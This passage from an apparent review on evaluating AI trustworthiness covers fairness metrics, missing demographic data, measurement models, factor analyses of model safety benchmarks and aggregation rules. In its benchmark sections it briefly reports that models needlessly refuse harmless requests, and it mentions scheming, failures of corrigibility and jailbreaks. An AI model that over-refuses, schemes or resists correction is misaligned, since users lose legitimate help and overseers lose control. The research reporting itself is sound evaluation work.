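Equal base rates and perfect prediction are the only exceptions for probability scores, but a program that only flags people, without scoring them, has a third. If it never flags anyone wrongly, its positive predictive value (PPV) is 1 and its false positive rate (FPR) is 0 whatever the base rate. For example, a program that flagged half of the reoffenders in each group and nobody else would have equal error rates and equal PPV across groups. The people it did not flag would still reoffend more often in the group with the higher base rate.

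These results make only some differences between groups unavoidable. Suppose that melanoma accounts for 10% of the lesions that light-skinned patients photograph and 2% of those that dark-skinned patients photograph. If a classifier caught 90% of melanomas and raised false alarms on 5% of harmless lesions in both groups, about 67% of its alarms would be correct on light skin and about 27% on dark skin. The difference in base rates makes that gap unavoidable at those error rates. But no theorem requires a classifier to have higher rates of both missed melanomas and false alarms on dark skin. If it does, the cause may be that its developers had too few images of dark skin.

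The theorem also takes the base rates as given. COMPAS's developers defined reoffending as a new arrest, so if the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing. A program could satisfy any of the fairness definitions when tested against arrest records and still fail the same definition if tested against the crimes people actually committed.

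Nor does the theorem show which definition to prefer. Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that they make no recommendation, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept. She does show how the use of a program can make one definition matter more. If a court gives flagged defendants a longer sentence, the difference between two groups in the average sentence of people who will not reoffend is

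(longer sentence − shorter sentence) × (difference in false positive rates).

With sentences of three years and one year, and false positive rates of 20% and 5%, this comes to 0.3 years, or almost four months. If a flag led to job training instead, a false positive would do the defendant little harm and might even help, and failing to flag people who needed the training could be more unfair. An evaluator who reports only one metric has therefore made a judgement, stated or not, about how people will use the system.

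### When nobody recorded the groups

Even after choosing a definition of fairness, an evaluator needs to know who belongs to each group. American lenders cannot legally collect an applicant's race for most loans other than mortgages, as Kallus, Mao and Zhou explain in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019). Such rules, meant to protect applicants, can make it harder to check whether a system treats them fairly. Health insurers often lack the same information because collecting it is expensive and patients may fear discrimination.

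The usual response is to guess group membership from a *proxy*, such as a recorded surname or address. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding uses census data to estimate the probability that a person with a given surname and address belongs to each racial group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, used this method in a case over car loans that Ally Bank settled for $98 million.

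Kallus and colleagues treat this as a problem of combining two datasets. The lender's records contain decisions and proxies for race, while the census contains the proxies and race itself, and nobody can match individuals across the two. They prove that even unlimited data of both kinds generally do not determine the difference between groups. This is another case of partial identification, as with loan applicants whose outcomes nobody observed.

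For example, a lender receives 1,000 applications from a district and approves 600. The census shows that 80% of the applicants belong to group A and 20% to group B, but the lender does not know who belongs to which. If it approved all 200 applicants in group B, it approved 400 of the 800 in group A, a rate of 100% for B and 50% for A. If it approved nobody in group B, it approved 600 of the 800 in group A, a rate of 0% for B and 75% for A. The gap, A's rate minus B's, could therefore be anywhere from −50 to +75 percentage points, so the evaluator cannot tell which group the lender favoured.

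In general, if a is the group's share of applicants and r is the share of all applicants whom the lender approved, the share who both belong to the group and received approval lies between

max(0, a + r − 1) and min(a, r).

These are the *Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds*. Dividing them by *a* gives the limits on the group's approval rate. For group A, the bounds are 0.4 and 0.6, and dividing by 0.8 gives limits of 50% and 75%.

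### What narrows the range

A better proxy narrows the range of possible gaps. Suppose the evaluator learns that the district has two neighbourhoods, with the same totals as before. The north has 800 applicants, 760 from A and 40 from B, and the lender approved 520 of them. The south has 200 applicants, 40 from A and 160 from B, and the lender approved 80. In the north, the lender approved between 0 and 40 people from B. In the south, it approved between 40 and 80 people from B, because at most 40 of the 80 successful applicants could have come from A. The lender therefore approved between 40 and 120 of B's 200 applicants, or 20% to 60%. For A, the rate is between 60% and 70%, so the gap is now between 0 and +50 points. The evaluator can conclude that A's approval rate was at least as high as B's, but can't determine the exact difference.

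The gap would be known exactly if every neighbourhood contained only one group, or if the lender approved everyone or nobody in each neighbourhood. Real proxies rarely come close to either condition.

The evaluator can also narrow the range by making an assumption. The most convenient one is that group membership makes no difference to approval within a neighbourhood. The lender would then have approved 65% of both groups in the north and 40% of both in the south, which gives a gap of 18.75 points. But this assumption rules out any favouring of A over B within a neighbourhood, which may be what the evaluator wants to investigate. A cruder method counts everyone in the north as A and everyone in the south as B, which gives a gap of 25 points. The evaluator cannot tell from the records whether either figure is right.

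Kallus and colleagues tested their method on 14,903 American mortgage applications. Mortgage lenders collect race, so the researchers could hide it, calculate the range of possible gaps from proxies and compare that range with the true gap. Using county, income or both as proxies, they found wide ranges that all contained the true gap but also contained zero. Assuming that the pattern of approvals changed only gradually with income helped a little. The researchers could then conclude that white applicants' approval rate was either higher than Black applicants' or about the same. The dataset contained no surnames, so they could not test the popular surname method.

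Their second test, which had a clearer result, used data on 4,891 patients and an algorithm that recommended high or low doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The researchers asked whether the algorithm recognised patients who needed a high dose equally well in each racial group. Genetic variants, which are related to both race and the right dose, were a strong proxy for race. With them, the algorithm did worse for Asian patients than for the others across the whole range of possible results. Adding the patients' current medicines narrowed the ranges further, but it was still unclear whether the algorithm did worse for white or Black patients.

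A wide range of possible values for a fairness metric can still be useful to an evaluator. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) considers a bank that knows its applicants' savings and occupations, and a census table that links occupation to ethnicity. Its method lists the combinations of all three that fit both sources and calculates a fairness metric for each. On a dataset of American incomes, women's rate of favourable decisions was less than 80% of men's in every combination, which American employment guidance treats as a possible sign of discrimination. A bank with this result would have reason to investigate even without knowing the exact ratio.

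Their simulations of 25,000 cases were less decisive. The range always contained the true gap in favourable decisions, but it was 57 percentage points wide on average. Ramineni and colleagues suggest using the average of all possible values as an estimate. Its errors averaged almost zero across the cases, but their standard deviation was about 15 points, so the estimate for any one bank could be far off. The range method was tested with only three yes-or-no variables, and the amount of calculation grows rapidly as variables are added.

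Some definitions of fairness would remain hard to check even if every record included race. *Counterfactual fairness* requires that a decision would have been the same if the applicant had belonged to another group, but nobody can observe the same applicant in both groups. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) presents a method for calculating a range for such measures too.

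### Whether weak proxies are enough

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) are more optimistic. In *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, they argue that an evaluator can correct for a proxy's mistakes without knowing anyone's actual race. They agree that treating a proxy as the truth can mislead. In one of their examples, based on COMPAS data, a proxy that guessed race from surnames gave a gap of 0.02 when the true gap was over 0.10.

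Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and a lender approves 70% of A and 50% of B. An evaluator infers each person's group from a proxy that is right 70% of the time and whose errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions. Of the people labeled A, 70% belong to A and 30% to B, so their approval rate is 64%. For those labeled B, the rate is 56%. The apparent gap is therefore 8 points instead of 20. If the evaluator knows the proxy's accuracy, she can calculate that the apparent gap is 40% of the true one and divide 8 by 0.4 to recover the 20 points.

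She can learn how accurate the proxy is by comparing it with others. If two proxies are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases. If she sees 58% agreement and assumes that the proxies do better than chance, she can work back to 70%. In general the groups differ in size and the proxies make different mistakes about each group, so the method needs three proxies. Each proxy can be fairly inaccurate, and Zhu and colleagues argue that weak proxies are preferable because they reveal less about individuals.

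The method depends heavily on the proxies making independent mistakes. If both proxies in the example misjudged the same people, they would always agree, so the evaluator would conclude that they were perfect and report the gap of 8 points. Proxies that all use names could easily share mistakes, for instance about people who took a spouse's surname.

On the COMPAS data, Zhu and colleagues used three programs that guessed race from names, with an average accuracy of 68.85%. When the guesses were treated as correct, the estimated gap in demographic parity was off by 41% to 51% of its true value, depending on the prediction model. The better version of their correction reduced these errors to between 11% and 31%. The remaining errors suggest that the correction's assumptions held only roughly. The result doesn't contradict Kallus and colleagues, who ask what the data show without such assumptions.

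### Small and intersecting groups

Recording everyone's race and sex removes the need for proxies, but comparing the races and then the sexes can still miss a serious disparity. Suppose a lender receives equal numbers of applications from Black women, Black men, white women and white men. It approves 80% of Black men and white women, but only 40% of Black women and white men. Its approval rate is 60% for each race and each sex, so neither comparison reveals the disparity. Mitchell and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who analysed failed discrimination lawsuits by Black women. The women could not establish sex discrimination because white women were not affected, or race discrimination because Black men were not affected.

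Checking every combination of attributes divides the test data into many small groups. Five skin tones, two sexes and four age bands make 40 groups. If the skin-lesion classifier's manufacturer spread 1,000 test images evenly over them, each group would have 25. A score of 20 out of 25 is consistent with a true accuracy from about 61% to 91%. If the manufacturer also tested each group for a difference at the usual 5% level, it could expect about two false alarms even if the classifier worked equally well for everyone. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for such comparisons, therefore selects groups to display by both the size of the disparity and the strength of the evidence for it.

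A metric may apply to only some members of a group, so the sample behind it can be even smaller than the group. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of vendor-controlled early warning systems, reports results for 42 people of unknown gender. The system correctly flagged 66.7% of those it should have flagged, with an interval from 44% to 88%. The published rates imply that it flagged 12 of only 18 such people. One attempt to make the system fairer raised the rate to 72.2%, a difference of one person.

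Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate how large a group must be before a gap in its outcomes counts as evidence of a disadvantage. Many audits report a problem whenever a gap exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 20 points, and so treat a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000. Their method tests whether chance could plausibly explain the gap, using one calculation for large groups and another for small ones. If a system rejects 30% of all applicants, a group of 10 needs at least six rejections to count as evidence. If it rejects 90%, a group whose members are all rejected needs at least 35 members. At that size, a system that rejected 90% of people regardless of group would reject every member only about 2.5% of the time.

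Testing whether a gap in rejection rates is statistically significant helps evaluators avoid mistaking noise for discrimination, but the test can also miss real discrimination. If the overall rejection rate were 90%, a system that rejected all 20 members of a small minority would pass. Its owner might then report that an audit found no violation, even though the audit could not have found one. With very large groups, the test will detect gaps too small to matter. Evaluators can avoid both misunderstandings by reporting the likely range of the gap for each group.

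Researchers have recently tried to make better use of limited data. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) argues that developers should consider how reliable each group's result is when training a system as well as when evaluating it. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) studies auditors who can choose which cases to give a system, so they don't have to wait for members of a small group to appear. Its metric is a form of demographic parity, which requires only the system's decisions. To compare error rates, auditors would also need the right answer for each case.

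*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) simulates audits on American census survey data, in which an auditor compares several ways of making a model fairer and recommends one. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels from these methods changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels changed it in 53.8%, so readers could easily misinterpret the first figure on its own. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the reruns also drew different samples of people. Tomar kept the true labels for evaluating the results, so the experiment shows how missing labels affect the choice of remedy, but not how uncertain they make estimates of the disparity.

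He also looked at cases where a method narrowed the gap between races or between sexes by at least one percentage point. In 69.9% of them, the method also widened a gap between combinations of race and sex or reduced accuracy for the worst-served combination. For ordinary reruns of the unmodified model, the figure was 55.0%. Much of the apparent harm to these smaller groups was therefore noise, and most of the excess over the 55.0% came from one method, which made the model less accurate for everyone. The worst-served combination also changed in 58.4% of comparisons between reruns. An audit that names the worst-served group should also report how often that group changes between reruns.

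## Whether the facets share one underlying property

An evaluator with good data on a system's accuracy but little on its fairness might hope to infer its fairness from its accuracy. Psychologists make similar inferences about cognitive ability, since people who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on an arithmetic test. Such inferences work for AI systems only if the facets of trustworthiness rise and fall together, as they would if one underlying property produced them all. Otherwise the evaluator has to test each facet separately.

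### Reflective and formative models

In a *reflective model*, a property causes the scores that researchers observe. VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, writes each score as

Xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ,

where η is the property, εᵢ is random error, and the *loading* λᵢ shows how strongly the score depends on the property. In a *formative model*, the components make up the property:

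η = λ₁X₁ + λ₂X₂ + … + λₙXₙ + ε.

Here each λ is a weight, and ε is a remainder that covers any part of the property missing from the list of components.

The Apgar score of newborns fits the formative model. Its five signs are heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points. A baby has a high score because its heart rate and the other signs are good, not the other way round.

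Under a reflective model with standardised scores and unrelated errors, the correlation between two scores should equal the product of their loadings, λᵢλⱼ. Facets with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should therefore correlate at 0.56. A formative model implies no particular correlation between scores, so the Apgar signs need not correlate.

The effect of leaving out a facet also depends on whether the facets share one property. Suppose that eight facets each have a loading of 0.7 on one property. Their average correlates with the property at 0.94, and the average of any seven of them at 0.93, so dropping one reduces precision only slightly. But a newborn with 0 points for breathing and 2 for everything else scores 8 out of 10, and if the doctor leaves out breathing, the score becomes 8 out of 8. *Treating reflective indicators as causal-formative indicators* (2016) gives the example of a company's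 performance, made up of productivity, profitability and market share. Removing profitability changes what "performance" means.

A lack of correlation between facets counts against a reflective model, but correlations alone cannot refute a formative model, because correlated facets fit either one. For example, a shortage of oxygen can lower all five Apgar signs at once, but the Apgar score is still a total that the doctor creates by adding them. Researchers therefore have to consider what they mean by the property. *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) advises them to decide the direction of causation and whether the items are interchangeable before choosing statistical checks.

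### Which model suits trustworthiness

Schlicker and colleagues' definition of trustworthiness is formative, even though it posits a hidden true value, as a reflective model does. It defines that value by a list of requirements. A system meets the accuracy requirement because it gives right answers, and it would be odd to say that its trustworthiness makes it give them. If the trustor removes fairness from her list, she changes what is being measured.

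On this account, actual trustworthiness is hidden because its components are hidden, just as the total of five hidden numbers is hidden. There need not be a further property behind the components. The remainder ε covers any of the trustor's requirements that are missing from the list. It is zero when the list is complete, but if an evaluator tests only five of a trustor's eight requirements, ε contains the other three.

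The reflective model fits better within a single facet. The skin-lesion classifier's true accuracy on dark skin largely determines how many test images of dark skin it gets right, and a second set of images would measure the same accuracy. If two such tests disagree, the evaluator has to find out what went wrong, whereas a system can be accurate and still handle personal data poorly without any error in the measurement.

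Simion and Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. This seems closer to a reflective model, in which an underlying property causes the observed facets, because a disposition produces behaviour. A conscientious employee, for example, may keep appointments and secrets because of a single trait. But the definition leaves open whether a machine has one such disposition or a separate one for each obligation.

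Even the components of a formative property can have a common cause. A company with careful engineers may make software that is accurate, fair and secure. Evaluators would need data to know whether this happens often enough for them to infer one facet from another.

### The scores of AI models

Researchers test whether the facets share one underlying property by scoring many AI models on many tests and checking which scores rise and fall together. A *factor* is a property inferred from such a pattern. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, present the strongest evidence for a single factor. They put 24 AI models through 904 scenarios, many of which tempt a model to misbehave. In one, a user cites experience at a startup accelerator to get the model to drop a sound criticism of a business plan. The scenarios cover 37 behaviours in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation,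 robustness, scheming and corrigibility (accepting human correction). An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the responses from 1 to 5.

The correlations between behaviours averaged 0.54, and 95.3% were positive. Petrova and Burden then calculated which weighted combination of the 37 standardised scores captured the most variation between models. This combination captured 60.2% of the variation, and the next best captured 7.8%. They compare the first combination to the general factor in research on human intelligence.

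They also cite a very high value, 0.978, of Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of whether items belong together. For standardised scores with an average correlation r, alpha is

α = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r),

so it increases with the number of items n. Thirty-seven behaviours with an average correlation of only 0.2 would still give an alpha of 0.90. The high alpha is therefore hardly separate evidence, since it follows from the average correlation of 0.54 and the length of the list.

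By contrast, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) concludes that one factor is not enough to explain models' results on eight safety benchmarks. The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and analysed the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variation but fitted badly. Its RMSEA, a standard measure of misfit, was 0.32, and only values below 0.06 count as a close fit. Two factors explained 69% of the variation and three explained 77%. The researchers consider at least two factors well established and the third less certain, because some of their criteria favoured two.

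The three factors were labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness correlated at only 0.01. Within refusal strictness, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful.

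A reflective model can fit a negative correlation by giving one score a negative loading. But the shared property can then hardly be trustworthiness, because an AI model with more of it meets one requirement better and another worse. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that needless refusals counted in a model's favour, the average correlation among the three benchmarks rose from −0.18 to 0.78. The three benchmarks thus give closely matching measures of how readily a model refuses, which users do not want to maximise.

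Even refusing harmful requests may involve more than one property. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed the responses of 81 models to 398 HarmBench prompts. Some prompts make a harmful request directly, some embed it in a longer context, and some ask for copyrighted text. The researchers fitted statistical models to 80% of the responses and used them to predict the rest. The best version with a single refusal ability gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of about 72%, compared with 77% for a version with a separate ability for each kind of prompt.

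Copyright prompts explain much of this gain, perhaps because a model can't reproduce a text it never memorised, even if it complies with the request. Without these prompts, separating direct from embedded requests raised the typical probability only from about 75% to 76%, although it helped in all five repetitions. Abilities on direct and embedded requests correlated at 0.785. One could reasonably call this a single property with some local variation, and almost any broad ability will fail a strict test for a single dimension if there is enough data.

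Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, cover more of what people usually include in trustworthiness. They ran 46 tests on 121 models and combined the results into nine scores. The scores for avoiding false statements and writing secure code had a correlation of 0.73. Models that were better at resisting *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, tended to score lower on answering harmless requests (a correlation of −0.39). Privacy had little to do with most other scores. Its correlations with them averaged 0.13 in absolute value, though it reached 0.38 with safety alignment, a score for handling harmful content properly. GPT-4o had the best privacy score, 91.1, but scored only 51.4 against jailbreaks, while Qwen3.5-27B scored 48.4 on privacy and 99.5 against jailbreaks.

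The privacy score may understate how closely privacy is related to the other facets. It averages four tests that range from whether a model reproduces email addresses from its training data to whether it judges privacy dilemmas as people do. If these tests have little in common, their average measures none of them well and would correlate weakly with almost any other score.

The designs of these studies differ in several ways that could affect the results:

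| Study | AI models | What the researchers compared | How they scored responses | Tests of needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 24 | 37 behaviours | One AI judge | No separate category |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | 8 benchmarks | Each benchmark's own method | Yes |
| Stewart and colleagues | 81 | 398 prompts from one benchmark | Average of two AI judges | No |
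| Deniz and colleagues | 121 | 9 scores from 46 tests | Fixed rules and several AI judges | Yes |

### Why the results differ

The figures of 60.2% and 47% make the disagreement look smaller than it is. They come from different statistical methods, and a factor can explain much of the variation even when some scores are negatively correlated with it. Average correlations are easier to compare. The average is 0.54 in Petrova and Burden and 0.10 across the eight benchmarks in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports a similar 0.107 for a varied set of alignment evaluations. That study included few models, but shuffling their scores at random mostly gave averages between −0.019 and 0.029, so the weak relationship is probably real. If one property affected all scores equally, it would explain about 54% of the variation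 in each score in the first study and about 10% in the other two.

Petrova and Burden's correlations might be inflated because a single judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored every behaviour. If the judge gave higher scores on every behaviour to models with a certain tone, the behaviours would correlate even if they had nothing else in common. Petrova and Burden asked people to rate 50 of the conversations, and the average human rating correlated with the judge's at 0.84, so the scores are not arbitrary. But people and the judge seldom picked out the same faults, with agreement of 0.11 on a scale where 1 means they chose exactly the same ones. If both were responding to a general impression, one would expect them to give similar ratings but pick out different faults.

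Using the same judges for every behaviour does not always produce a single factor. Stewart and colleagues used the same two judges for every prompt and still found more than one dimension. Petrova and Burden have published their scenarios and scores, so other researchers could use different judges for different behaviours and see how far the correlations fall.

Some of the separate factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found may also partly reflect how the benchmarks were scored, since tests scored the same way can correlate for that reason alone. All four benchmarks in the refusal factor used a language model as judge. Only the two in the contextual-harm factor used text matching, and the two in the truthfulness factor used other trained scoring programs. Scoring is less likely to explain why models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones, a pattern Deniz and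 colleagues also found with different tests.

The choice of behaviours probably matters more. A cautious model can do well in most of Petrova and Burden's six categories, none of which covers needless refusal. The studies that tested for needless refusal found negative correlations. The choice of behaviours cannot be the whole explanation, because truthfulness and refusal strictness were also unrelated. But a list of similar requirements can make trustworthiness look more unified than it would to a trustor who also wants useful answers.

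How evaluators define the facets can matter as much as which ones they include. Imagine many skin-lesion classifiers whose accuracies on light and dark skin vary equally and correlate at 0.8. An analyst who treats the two accuracies as facets will find one factor that explains 90% of the variation. Another analyst uses the same data but takes average accuracy as one facet and the gap between the groups as the other. For accuracies L and D,

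Cov(L + D, L − D) = Var(L) − Var(D),

which is zero when the two vary equally. The second analyst therefore finds no correlation between performance and fairness. Both are right about the classifiers, but only the first would conclude that a single property explains nearly everything.

The small number of models is a less convincing explanation for the large first factor. Petrova and Burden also analysed random data of the same size, where the largest factor rarely captured more than 5.34 of the 37 units, or 14%, so chance is very unlikely to have produced 60.2%. But the small sample could easily have hidden other factors. A second property that affected only three behaviours could capture at most about three units, too few to distinguish from noise.

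The 24 models are also not independent. The five best-scoring models all came from Anthropic or OpenAI, and the three worst came from Mistral. The general factor may largely reflect how much safety training each company does, and Petrova and Burden acknowledge that similar training for many behaviours could explain their result. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, warn of a similar problem with public leaderboards, where many entries are variants of a few base models.

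General capability could be another common cause, since a model needs to understand a situation to behave well in it. Petrova and Burden's general factor correlated at 0.72 with an independent index of capability across the 19 models that had a score on it. They conclude that capability explains about 52% of the variation in the factor. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.88, which would put that share between about 16% and 78%.

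A rough calculation shows what removing capability would do. If each behaviour has a squared loading of 0.54 on the general factor, and capability is related to the behaviours only through that factor, the average correlation among models of equal capability would be

(0.54 − 0.54 × 0.52) / (1 − 0.54 × 0.52) ≈ 0.36.

Capability could explain much of the pattern but not all of it. The correlation between capability and good behaviour also may not be causal, because companies that can afford to train the most capable models can also afford more safety training.

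The evidence seems to favour a modest general factor alongside several narrower ones. Hardy and colleagues tested such structures on capability benchmarks, using over 4,000 models. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out responses better than a general factor alone. Nobody has shown the same for a broad set of trustworthiness facets, but this structure would explain why a study of similar behaviours finds mostly the general factor, while studies of more varied behaviours find several factors.

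### One dimension in users' opinions

People's opinions of AI models are more unified across facets than the models' scores are. In *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues asked 752 people in the United Kingdom about the language model they used most. Their questionnaire, PT-LLM-8, has one statement for each of eight facets, including accuracy, privacy, fairness and safety. Each statement begins "I trust my primary LLM will", and users rate it from 0 to 10.

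The researchers looked for a structure in half the users' answers and tested it on the other half. In the first half, one factor explained 64.3% of the variation and the next only 8.4%. In the second half, one index of fit was good and another, an RMSEA of 0.09, was mediocre, even after they allowed some pairs of statements to correlate for reasons other than the common factor. They reasonably conclude that a single overall score can summarise the answers.

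This result concerns perceived trustworthiness. Users can often check whether an answer is accurate, but they can see little of what a company does with their data, so many probably infer privacy from their general impression. Their ratings of accuracy and privacy correlated at 0.66, although Deniz and colleagues found that in the models themselves, privacy was largely unrelated to the other facets. The shared wording of the statements may also have encouraged similar answers.

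Petrova and Burden compared AI models, while Yankouskaya and colleagues compared people, each of whom rated one model. If some people are more trusting than others, answers to all eight statements will rise and fall together across people, even if everyone uses the same model. The single dimension could therefore exist without any corresponding property in the models.

### From a factor to a cause

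Even if a single factor fit the scores perfectly, that would not show that one property causes them. VanderWeele distinguishes the *basic* reflective model, which describes how scores correlate, from the *structural* one, in which the property is also what affects other outcomes. Factor analysis tests only the basic model. Under the structural model, an intervention that changes the property should change every score in proportion to its loading, and if one score is related to a later outcome, the others should be too.

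VanderWeele applies the second prediction to a five-statement questionnaire on life satisfaction. Four of the statements are associated with the risk of dying during the study period, but the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", has practically no association with it. He concludes that no single property explains the relationship with mortality, even if the statements fit one factor well. An evaluator could do the same with AI systems by checking whether each facet predicts the incidents that users later report.

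Interventions are easier with AI models than with people because developers often retrain their models. Deniz and colleagues compared successive versions in seven model families. In four, the overall score rose while the privacy score fell. GPT-5 scored 3.8 points higher than GPT-4o overall but 21.7 points lower on privacy. If the facets all loaded positively on one property, an increase in that property should have raised both scores.

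Companies change many things between versions, so these comparisons can't clearly isolate the effect of any one change. A better test would train a model to improve on one facet and measure the effect on the others. Petrova and Burden suggest that such training might carry over to other behaviours if they share a factor. Their correlations make this worth trying, but the same correlations would appear if companies had trained each behaviour separately and some had done more training on all of them.

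### Whether a formative index measures anything

If trustworthiness is formative, someone has to choose its components and their weights. A critic may object that the resulting index is only a product of those choices and not a measurement. Stewart and colleagues adopt a condition that seems to support this objection. The condition, from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues, is that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. An Apgar total cannot meet this condition, because it does not cause the signs that the doctor adds up.

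VanderWeele objects to treating an index as if it were the underlying reality. He cites a study of 76,362 nurses that measured social integration by adding up points for attending religious services, taking part in community groups, having close friends and being married. Nurses in the top quarter of this index had a 21% lower rate of heart disease than those in the bottom quarter. But when the researchers examined the components separately, only frequent attendance at religious services was clearly associated with a lower rate. A hospital could make a similar mistake if its index of trustworthiness predicted harm to patients only because the index included accuracy. Buying a system with better explanations would then raise the index without reducing that harm.

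The critic is right that no data can show whether skin colour deserves as many Apgar points as heart rate. But once doctors have agreed on the rule, a baby's score is a matter of fact, and a doctor who miscounts the heartbeats gets it wrong. Whether a system meets the requirements on a trustor's list is likewise a matter of fact. Each component can satisfy Borsboom's condition even though the total does not. This does not count against the relative account of Schlicker and colleagues, but it is more of a problem for anyone who publishes a single index as a system's trustworthiness for everybody.

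A reflective model also requires such decisions. "All measures are formative in that they are formed from observed indicators," VanderWeele writes, adding that all are also reflective because a more complex reality lies behind them. *Treating reflective indicators as causal-formative indicators* likewise argues that a score for an individual has to be calculated from the indicators. Petrova and Burden's general score depends on the 37 behaviours they chose, just as an Apgar score depends on its five signs.

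VanderWeele accepts an average of several components as an outcome if the people using it value the components equally, but trustors often don't. For example, a patient who mainly fears a missed melanoma has little reason to accept an average that weights privacy as heavily as accuracy.

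## How facets are combined into one judgement

A hospital choosing between several systems needs a way to weigh their facets against each other, whether or not the facets share a cause. An *aggregation rule* turns several facet scores into one score, ranking or verdict.

Suppose the hospital is comparing three diagnostic systems and scores each out of 100 for accuracy, fairness and robustness. To get the fairness score, it works out the percentage of illnesses the system detects in each of two groups of patients, then subtracts the difference in percentage points from 100.

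| System | Accuracy | Fairness | Robustness | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 55 | 90 | 80.0 | 77.8 | 55 |
| B | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 78 |
| C | 88 | 70 | 80 | 79.3 | 79.0 | 70 |

A has the highest mean, C the highest geometric mean and B the highest minimum.

### What the common rules assume

The *weighted mean* multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to 1. It allows full *compensation*, meaning a high score on one facet can make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, as in the table, a point gained on accuracy makes up for a point lost on fairness, even if fairness is already very low. The weights therefore set the exchange rates between facets. If accuracy and robustness have equal weights, A has the highest mean when the weight on fairness is below 36%, C when it is between 36% and 43%,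 and B when it is above 43%.

The *geometric mean* multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. The lower a score is, the more another score has to rise to make up for each point it loses, because what matters is the proportion lost. If A's fairness fell from 55 to 54, its accuracy would have to rise by almost 1.8 points to keep the mean the same. If any facet scores zero, the mean is zero.

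The *minimum* does not let high scores make up for a low one. Even if A scored 100 on accuracy and robustness, its total would still be 55. The drawback is that the minimum ignores every facet except the weakest, so a system with three scores of 78 ranks above one with 77, 100 and 100.

A *veto* is less drastic. The evaluator sets a minimum score for one or more facets, excludes any system that falls below any minimum, and ranks the rest by another rule. If the hospital requires a fairness score of at least 60, it excludes A, and C has the higher mean of the remaining two.

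*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that a weighted mean cannot replace a veto. If a facet that somebody regards as critical has a weight w below 1, a system that scores 0 on it and 100 on all the others has a mean of 100 × (1 − w). With a weight of 0.2, the mean is 80, which is higher than that of a system that scores 75 on every facet. A higher weight makes such cases rarer but can't rule them out. The paper therefore allows systems to be ranked by a composite score only after they have met the critical requirements.

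### Facets that interact

A weighted mean also assumes that an extra point of accuracy is worth the same whether or not a system is fair. In *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023) regard this as a major limitation and suggest the *Choquet integral*, which gives a weight to every group of facets as well as to every facet.

To calculate it for A, we put the scores in ascending order: 55 for fairness, 90 for robustness and 95 for accuracy. All three facets reach 55, two of them reach 90, and only accuracy reaches 95. If μ is the weight of a group, A's total is

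55 + (90 − 55) × μ(accuracy and robustness) + (95 − 90) × μ(accuracy).

If each facet has a weight of 1/3 and the weight of a group is the sum of its members' weights, this gives 80, the ordinary mean. If the hospital thinks accuracy and fairness are worth less without each other, it could take 0.05 off the weight of every group that contains one of them but not the other. This subtracts 0.05 from a system's mean for every point of difference between its accuracy and its fairness. A then scores 78.0, B 78.0 and C 78.4, so C comes first. If the hospital takes off 0.1 instead, B comes first.

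*BACQ* (2024), a proposal for benchmarking quantum computers, uses the Choquet integral so that a weak score on one criterion reduces the benefit of a strong score on another. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024), which is about ranking countries, recommends the integral when criteria are correlated. Two tests of nearly the same thing can be given a smaller combined weight than the sum of their separate weights, which avoids counting the same strength twice.

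This flexibility requires many weights. Ten facets form 1,022 groups, not counting the full set, and each group needs its own weight. If an evaluator allows interactions only between pairs, she still has to choose ten weights and 45 interactions. Even then, the rule may not fit people's preferences. *As simple as possible but not simpler in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2019) describes a dean who compares students by their marks in mathematics and physics. The Choquet integral could represent the dean's preferences within each of two sets of students, but representing both sets together required a more general version, in which the weights change with the level of the marks.

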